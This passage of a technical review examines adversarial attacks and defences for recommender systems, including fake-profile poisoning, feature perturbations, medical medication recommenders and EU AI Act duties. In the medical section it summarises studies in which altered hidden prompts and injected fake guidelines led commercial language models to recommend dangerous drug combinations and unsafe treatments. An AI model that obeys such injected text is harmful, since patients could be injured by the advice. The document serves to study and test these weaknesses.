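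In real recommenders too, users with longer vectors can tolerate larger perturbations. PamaCF therefore gives them a larger perturbation budget, though the budget grows less than proportionally with vector length. With a fixed ε, the perturbation relative to vector length is four times as large for a user whose vector is half the average length as for one whose vector is twice the average. PamaCF reduces this ratio to about two.

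PamaCF doesn't remove the doubt about embedding norms, because its formula compares each vector with the current average. If all the vectors double in length, every budget stays the same and every perturbation becomes half as large relative to its vector.

The poisoning test covered four kinds of fake profile. Random profiles interact with the promoted item and arbitrary others, while bandwagon profiles interact with the promoted item and popular ones. The DP and Rev attacks choose their profiles' interactions by optimisation. The attackers had no access to the recommender's internals. The table gives the share of genuine users who had a promoted item in their top 50. That share was zero before the attack.

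| Dataset and attack | MF with BPR | With APR | With PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.070% |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.064% |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.021% |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.079% |
| Yelp, random | 0.035% | 0.012% | 0.010% |
| Yelp, bandwagon | 0.073% | 0.057% | 0.028% |
| Yelp, DP | 0.223% | 0.185% | 0.135% |
| Yelp, Rev | 0.153% | 0.098% | 0.045% |
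| MIND (news), random | 0.032% | 0.083% | 0.012% |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169% | 0.068% | 0.016% |
| MIND, DP | 0.023% | 0.008% | 0.000% |

APR reduced the promoted items' exposure in seven cases and increased it in four. Some of the increases on Gowalla are well within the variation between runs, but the one on MIND is not. SharpCF, which Chen and colleagues developed from their work on sharp minima, raised exposure under all four attacks on Gowalla even though it made the recommendations more accurate. Stability under small shifts of the embeddings therefore doesn't reliably predict resistance to fake profiles. One possible reason is that adversarial training also fits the false records, and makes what the model learns from them as stable as what it learns from the genuine ones.

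PamaCF beat both the undefended model and the best rival defence in every case. The paper gives the average reduction against the best rival as 44.92% in its introduction and 49.92% in its results section, while the eleven figures in its table average 48.9%. PamaCF also improved ordinary accuracy. On Gowalla, it raised Recall@20, the average share of a user's held-out items that reach their top 20, from 11.35% to 13.48%, while APR raised it to 13.06%.

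These results are encouraging, but all the exposures are tiny and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew that the operator used PamaCF could train a copy with it and optimise the fake profiles against the copy. The same researchers published a related method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training, in 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that such training can improve both accuracy and robustness.

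### Perturbing image features instead of pixels

For recommenders that use photographs, the natural counterpart to APR would perturb the pixels during training. Tang and colleagues decided against this because it would require training the image network together with the recommender. The image network has so many parameters that it would probably overfit the sparse purchase data, and passing gradients through the whole network at each training step would be slow.

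Their method, Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), perturbs the extracted features:

s′(u, i) = pᵤ · (qᵢ + E(cᵢ + Δᵢ)), with ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The notation is the same as in VBPR, except that each user has one vector instead of two. The rest of the training follows APR, starting from a trained VBPR model. Training adjusts the embeddings and the projection E but leaves the image network unchanged.

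AMR improved NDCG@10 from 0.1157 to 0.1230 on Pinterest and from 0.1113 to 0.1171 on Amazon. The gain was largest for new items, which the model must rank by their images alone. On Pinterest, NDCG@10 doubled for these items and rose by 2.2% for other items.

A change Δ in the features can move a user's score by at most ‖Eᵀpᵤ‖ · ‖Δ‖, so AMR has to keep the first factor small compared with the gaps between items' scores. It can't control the second factor, which depends on how strongly the image network, which AMR does not retrain, reacts to the pixels. Because the score is linear in the features, a feature shift fifty times as long as the training budget can change the score by fifty times as much.

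Such a shift is plausible, since even the weakest attack in the sandal experiment moved the standard network's features by about 5.4. Tang and colleagues initially tried training budgets of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. If the two groups scaled their features the same way, that shift would be 54 times the budget of a model trained at 0.1. Establishing what AMR protects against would require measuring how far realistic pixel changes move the features and training with a budget that covers them. AMR also doesn't perturb the embeddings pᵤ and qᵢ, so it isn't designed to provide stability when they shift.

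### Images and text together

A seller can change both the photograph and the description on a product page. Xian and colleagues found that perturbing the two separately wastes some of the effort. An attacker who wants to reach many users sums their gradients, once for the image features and once for the text features. Because some users respond mostly to images and others mostly to text, different users dominate the two sums, and the image may move towards one group while the text moves towards another. Xian and colleagues call this a gradient mismatch. To check for it, they listed the users who contributed most to each sum and found little overlap.

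The mismatch matters for defence because a model that trains on weak perturbations learns to resist only those. Their method, UAT-MC, adds a term to the loss that the perturbation tries to raise:

L(Θ, Δ) + α · [cos(g_image, g_text) for item i + cos(g_image, g_text) for item j]

Here g_image and g_text are the gradients of the perturbed BPR loss with respect to the image and text features. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, and α sets the weight of this alignment. The method takes one normalised step for each set of features, with a budget of 10% of the feature vector's length. It then updates the recommender on the clean and perturbed losses, as APR does. Because an operator can't know which products a seller will promote, UAT-MC perturbs the items in every triplet it draws rather than a fixed list of targets.

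Tying the budget to the features partly avoids the norm problem, because the features come from networks trained beforehand and the recommender can't make them longer. The recommender can still give them less weight, which is a real defence but may lose useful information.

Xian and colleagues tested VBPR and MMGCN, a graph model, on their three Amazon datasets. The attack used ten-step PGD with aligned gradients, again to promote products with few interactions. The first four numerical columns show the share of users whose top 50 recommendations include a promoted product. "Separate" training perturbs images and text without aligning them.

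| Dataset and model | Undefended, before | Undefended, after | Separate, after | UAT-MC, after | Recall@10 lost with UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667% | 4.143% | 2.451% | 1.544% | 5% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622% | 3.421% | 0.516% | 0.520% | 17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025% | 7.279% | 0.029% | 0.026% | 13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024% | 0.581% | 0.044% | 0.041% | 18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036% | 1.438% | 0.312% | 0.038% | 13% |
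| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014% | 9.134% | 0.036% | 0.032% | 8% |

Training on perturbed features protected the models well in most cases, even without alignment. These PGD results are easier to interpret than the earlier ones on embeddings, because ten steps of ε/8 can't produce a perturbation larger than 1.25ε.

Alignment made a clear difference only for VBPR on Baby and Clothing. The proposed reason, that it gives the model stronger perturbations to train on, doesn't fit the numbers very well, so the alignment term may act in some other way. Aligning the gradients in attacks on undefended models raised the promoted products' exposure by at most 3.4% in relative terms, yet adding alignment to adversarial training on Clothing cut the remaining exposure from 0.312% to 0.038%. Image and text features at the same position in their vectors may also represent different things, so a high cosine between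 the gradients doesn't guarantee that both push towards the same users.

Xian and colleagues describe the effect on recommendation quality as minimal, which is fair for the alignment step. It lowered recall by at most about three percentage points more than separate training did. But compared with the undefended models, UAT-MC lost between 5% and 18% of recall, and an online shop would notice the larger losses.

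APR and AMR made recommendations more accurate, whereas UAT-MC made them less accurate. The way the researchers chose their settings may explain much of this difference. He and colleagues picked ε and λ for the best accuracy on validation data, which favours perturbations mild enough to reduce overfitting. Xian and colleagues wanted robustness, and when they varied λ and α, they found that higher accuracy usually came with greater vulnerability. A gain in accuracy at one setting therefore does not show that stronger protection would also avoid a loss of accuracy.

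## What follows for safety-critical uses

In the experiments so far, perturbations worsened recommendations of songs, shoes and venues. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that recommenders are also used in healthcare, where a bad suggestion can injure someone. Whether the fragility matters in healthcare depends on much more than the model.

### What counts as safety-critical

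A recommender is safety-critical if a wrong output can lead to injury or comparable harm through a realistic chain of events in ordinary use. Illness and serious mental harm count as comparable, but lost money and wasted time do not. The chain must be realistic because almost any recommender could contribute to an injury somehow, for example if a customer trips in recommended sandals.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make similar distinctions. They count psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to perform everyday tasks, but exclude purely financial loss. They also require the danger to be more than theoretical.

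| Recommender | What a wrong output can do | Safety-critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Medication suggestion | Put two drugs together that interact dangerously | Yes |
| Treatment ranking | Leave the effective treatment off the list | Yes. An omission can injure as well. |
| Job matching | Cost someone a job, perhaps because of sex or ethnicity | Usually not, though the harm can be serious |
| News feed | Show a poor article, or show self-harm content to a vulnerable person for weeks | Rarely for a single error; possibly for a lasting pattern |
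| Clothing shop | Show the wrong sandals | No, unless it also sells things like climbing harnesses |

The same model could rank sandals in one company and painkillers in another, so an operator can't read the answer off the architecture.

### From a fragile model to an injury

The argument that laboratory fragility makes such recommenders dangerous needs five premises:

1. The deployed model is fragile.
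2. Someone can reach the input to which it is fragile, and gains from changing it.
3. The change survives preprocessing and, where necessary, retraining.
4. No person or rule catches the resulting error.
5. The error causes harm.

All five conditions have to hold for the same change. For example, a large change to a patient's record may easily survive preprocessing, but a nurse is more likely to notice it.

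Only the second premise depends on an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns new data that differ from the training data. A hospital that starts treating a different group of patients may get wrong suggestions even if no one has tampered with anything. As with model updates, worst-case perturbations are a poor guide to how often this happens.

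### How far the evidence reaches into medicine

The main experiments used data from Pinterest, Amazon, Yelp, Gowalla, MovieLens and Last.fm, so any conclusion about medicine is an extrapolation. Medication recommenders differ in ways that could raise or lower the risk. *SafeDrug* (2021), a recommender trained on the MIMIC-III hospital records, suggests a set of drugs at once, typically about 20. A hospital also chooses from far fewer drugs than Gowalla has venues, so there may be fewer near-ties that a small change could flip. But a single wrong drug in the set can injure someone.

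*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) calls drug recommendation a safety-critical scenario and says that researchers should investigate its vulnerability. That is a reason to run the experiment, not a result. Most of the available results concern neighbouring systems:

- Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, fooled medical image classifiers in three clinical domains, both with and without access to the model.
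- *MedAttacker* (2021) describes black-box attacks on networks that predict a patient's future health from electronic records, tested on three real datasets.
- *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) covers systems that look for new uses of existing drugs in a network of medical facts. The attacker inserts false facts, alters the query, or does both, and the two methods reinforce each other. In the strongest case, the score for producing the attacker's chosen link between a drug and a disease rose from 0 to 0.46.

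These results make fragility in a medication recommender more plausible, but none of them measures it.

Two studies of language models are more relevant here because the models did suggest medication. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on patient notes from MIMIC-III and altered the hidden prompt that tells the model what to do. The share of answers with dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.50% to 80.60%. The change to the prompt was large, and the added text was designed to produce the harmful answers. The model therefore failed by obeying the text, whereas the panda classifier failed because of a change with no meaning. The attacker also has to control the hidden prompt, as the company that builds a medical chatbot does.

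*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* describes tests of three commercial models in 216 simulated conversations with patients. In 108 trials, the researchers injected text that promoted an unsafe treatment.

| Scenario | Unsafe advice obtained |
|---|---|
| Red ginseng | 45 of 45 |
| Opioids | 33 of 36 |
| Drugs in pregnancy | 15 of 18 |
| Toxic effects on the central nervous system | 9 of 9 |
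| Total | 102 of 108 (94%) |

Two of the models failed in all 36 trials and the third failed in 30. Some injections were tailored to the patient's circumstances, while others cited fake meta-analyses and guidelines. A convincing fake guideline might deceive a doctor too, so these results measure how easily false evidence misleads the models more than how sensitive they are to small changes. The results are still the most relevant evidence here because they show that commercial safeguards let dangerous advice through.

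There is little direct evidence from real use. There is good evidence that someone who controls what a medical language model reads can make it recommend something dangerous, but the tests used stored notes or simulated patients, so no real person received the advice. The tests also can't show how often anyone attempts such an attack. For small perturbations of a conventional medication recommender, the evidence is mainly analogies with shop recommenders and other medical software.

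### Motive, access and preprocessing

Finlayson and Kohane argue that the money in healthcare gives people reasons to commit fraud, and they describe how attacks on medical models could help them do it. A drug company that wants its product ranked higher has much the same motive as an online seller, and a patient seeking opioids may also want to influence what the system recommends.

Who has access is harder to establish because it differs for every input. Outsiders can't write to a hospital's embedding tables, but a patient can give false answers on an intake form, a supplier may be able to edit a product description, and whoever maintains a shared database of drug facts can change what many hospitals read.

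Preprocessing can stop an attack completely, as simulated compression did with the pixel attack in the short-video experiment. Medical systems often convert free text to standard codes, which could likewise block attacks that alter wording. If "ibuprofen" and a promotional description of it are given the same code, the recommender never receives the promotional wording. The conversion doesn't help against a false diagnosis, which gets the same code as a true one.

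Retraining matters only for attacks that have to keep working, such as a supplier's new description that needs to work for months, because the next version of the model may respond differently. It doesn't matter for an attack that has to work only once, such as altering one patient's form.

### Clinicians and interaction checkers

A clinician usually reviews a drug recommender's suggestion before it reaches the patient, and often a program also checks each new drug against those the patient already takes. These checks are the main reason a wrong suggestion doesn't necessarily injure the patient, but they can fail along with the recommender.

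Some new checkers are learned models. *MARD* (2026) describes one that retrieves information about two drugs and predicts how they interact. When the researchers replaced this information with material about a different kind of interaction, the model's prediction changed to another kind in 63% of cases. They take this to confirm that the model uses what it retrieves, as a checker should when the information is correct. But it also means that false information in a database shared by the recommender and the checker could mislead both. A fixed table of forbidden pairs has no gradient to exploit, though it too depends on a correct list of the patient's drugs.

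Clinicians also have to pick out the warnings that matter. *SafeDrug* reports that 8.08% of drug pairs in MIMIC-III prescriptions are known to interact. A patient on 20 drugs has 190 drug pairs, so at this rate about 15 of them interact. Many of these interactions may be mild, or the doctor may have knowingly accepted the risk. If the checker warned about all of them, the warning about a dangerous suggestion would appear alongside about 15 that the clinician had already dismissed.

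### One prescription

Suppose a hospital uses a recommender to rank painkillers for a patient who takes warfarin, which reduces blood clotting. Paracetamol scores 2.1 and ibuprofen 1.9, which is the right order because taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding. A supplier then rewrites the description of its ibuprofen in a catalogue that the recommender reads, and ibuprofen's score rises to 2.2, putting it above paracetamol.

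The model is therefore vulnerable to changes in wording, and the supplier has access and a motive. If the hospital replaces descriptions with drug codes before ranking, the attack fails. Otherwise ibuprofen appears first, and the interaction checker compares it with the patient's other drugs and warns about warfarin. But if a different clinic prescribed the warfarin and nobody recorded it here, the checker gives no warning. The recommender lacks the same information, so one gap in the record disables two protections. The clinician may still ask what else the patient takes. If not, the patient may take a few tablets without any trouble, or take them for weeks and have a serious bleed.

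The number of patients an attack injures depends on both the checker and the clinicians, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose the altered description puts ibuprofen first for 10,000 patients on warfarin, and the checker misses 5% of these suggestions, or 500. If clinicians accept 20% of those, 100 patients get the drug, and if 3% of them bleed, the attack injures three people. But clinicians may rely on the checker and accept 80% of what it passes, in which case 400 patients get the drug and twelve are injured. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing how often clinicians accept wrong suggestions *after the checker has passed them*, which a study of clinicians working without a checker doesn't measure.

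### When errors feed into later recommendations

This example has one suggestion and one decision. Other recommenders make a series of choices, and each choice affects the information available for the next. Reinforcement learning trains a system to make such a series by rewarding it for the total result instead of for each choice separately.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Recommender Systems*, attacked such a system on three sets of Amazon data. To find a product, it starts at the user and moves along the links of a graph, in paths of length 4. Its "state", the input to each choice, consists of embeddings. The researchers perturbed the state with the familiar sign-gradient formula, using the error in the system's prediction of future reward as the loss. They also tried several other methods, and trained a separate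 network to detect the attacks from the system's choices. The results for beauty products were:

| Perturbation of the state | NDCG lost | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the coordinate with the largest gradient, ε = 0.1 | 51% | 89% |
| Sign step, ε = 0.5 | 48% | 87% |
| JSMA, a method from image research | 45% | 79% |
| DeepFool, another such method | 40% | 84% |
| Normalised gradient, ε = 1.0 | 16% | 12% |
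| Parts of the state swapped with another state | 2% | 90% |

Small computed changes can halve the accuracy of this kind of recommender too. The detector is less reassuring than its high figures suggest, because it caught nearly all the harmless swaps but missed almost nine in ten of the normalised-gradient attacks, which still reduced accuracy by a sixth.

The weak effect of the normalised gradient is odd because, by the printed formulas, that perturbation is twice as long as the sign step and points in the direction in which the loss should rise fastest. It did no better even with ε at 20. Wang and colleagues conclude that embeddings behave differently from pixels, but an implementation error could also explain the result, as could a loss that tracks recommendation accuracy poorly. They report no random perturbations of equal size, so it is unclear how much of the damage depends on the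 computed direction.

When researchers perturbed only the steps at which the system strongly preferred one option, a third to a half of the total, they did damage comparable to attacking every step. Attacks also get harder to detect as they become rarer. In one test where attacks made up 11.8% of the examples, the detector found only 40.1% of them.

For medicine, the main limitation is that nobody responded to the recommendations. The data were fixed, so an early error could affect the later steps of a path but not what the user did next. In a hospital, if a system suggests a drug dose every hour, a wrong dose changes the patient's blood pressure, and the new reading becomes the system's next input.

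Such errors may fade or grow. Suppose each round adds an error e and carries over a fraction a of the existing one:

new error = a · old error + e

If a is 0.5, the total error settles at 2e, and if a is 0.9, it settles at 10e. If a is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until someone intervenes. A test that perturbs one recommendation and measures one result can determine e but not a. Measuring a requires a realistic simulation of how patients respond, or careful monitoring in use.

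### Tests a deployer should run

A hospital that buys such a system can test the premises one at a time. It should begin by listing every input and everyone who can change it, including intake forms, clinical notes, laboratory results, drug descriptions, prompts and shared databases. Inputs that outsiders can change need worst-case tests. For inputs that only the operator can change, such as embeddings, it's more useful to measure how far they move between two model versions and test shifts of that size.

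Testers should use the data to set the size of a perturbation. Two measurements of the same blood sample differ slightly, so a clinician would consider a change within that range small. For diagnoses, "small" could mean one or two plausible coding errors, and for text, an edit that leaves the medical content intact. Within these limits, testers should use multi-step perturbations, with random changes of the same size as a control. They should compute the perturbations against the whole system, including preprocessing and the checker, as with the detectors for altered photographs. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) comes with a software library for testing recommenders, but the review focuses largely on fake users, which are a more obvious problem for shops than for hospitals.

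The tester also has to measure harm. NDCG treats two errors alike if they move the right drug down by the same number of places, even if one puts a near-equivalent drug in its place and the other puts a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. *SafeDrug* shows how far accuracy and harm can diverge. Its operator sets a target for the interaction rate, and the researchers trained it with several different targets:

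| Target | Actual interaction rate | Drugs per patient | Overlap with the doctors' prescriptions | Interacting pairs per patient (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0073 | 13.8 | 0.420 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0254 | 17.6 | 0.474 | 3.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.0381 | 18.9 | 0.508 | 6.4 |
| 0.06 | 0.0589 | 19.9 | 0.521 | 11.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.0722 | 20.8 | 0.525 | 14.8 |

The overlap is the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column is approximate because it multiplies the interaction rate by the number of possible pairs for the average number of drugs.

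Raising the target from 0.04 to 0.08 more than doubles the interacting pairs but also slightly improves the overlap. An attack with the same effect would look like a small gain in accuracy. The two rise together because the doctors' own prescriptions contain many interactions, so a model that copies the prescriptions more closely also copies the interactions. The actual rate also exceeded the target in the first two rows, so the target is not a strict limit. A hospital that wants a guaranteed limit needs a fixed rule applied to the final list.

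If a tester tries 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no dangerous suggestions, the true rate of dangerous suggestions could still be as high as about 0.1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). A hospital that makes 100,000 recommendations a year could then make as many as 100 dangerous ones. The limit doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose their cases at random.

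The hospital should repeat the tests after every retraining and whenever the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the database. Any of these changes can shrink a gap between scores that used to be safely wide. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends several layers of protection after deployment, when a model starts to interact with users and outside data in real time.

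If a system fails the tests, adversarial training will not necessarily fix it. In a comparison of defences, *Robust Recommender System* (2023) reports that the training helped ordinary recommenders but tended to make sequence models significantly less accurate. A medication recommender that processes a patient's visits in order might lose accuracy in the same way.

### Legal duties in the European Union

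Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"). Systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

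The article asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no perturbation size, test or pass mark. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms to those used in machine learning research.

The AI Act's "high-risk" category covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to safety, so it is not the same as "safety-critical". According to the European Commission, a system can qualify if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs third-party assessment. Annex III includes employment, so software that matches candidates to jobs can be high-risk although a wrong match seldom injures anyone. A medication recommender qualifies if it counts as a medical device that needs third-party assessment. Classification depends heavily on the provider's intended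 purpose, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a disclaimer against high-risk uses won't help a provider whose marketing encourages them.

An ordinary clothing shop fits neither description, and a news feed usually doesn't either. If an AI system is part of a very large online platform, the authorities start from the risk assessments and audits that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires.

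None of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One stated reason was that technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining can alter how a model responds to perturbations, but it is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change.

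The duties for medical devices could still shrink. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including Article 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also moved machinery, but not medical devices, to a part of the Act where Article 15 doesn't apply directly. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices there too, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. Their robustness duties would then have to come from medical device law.
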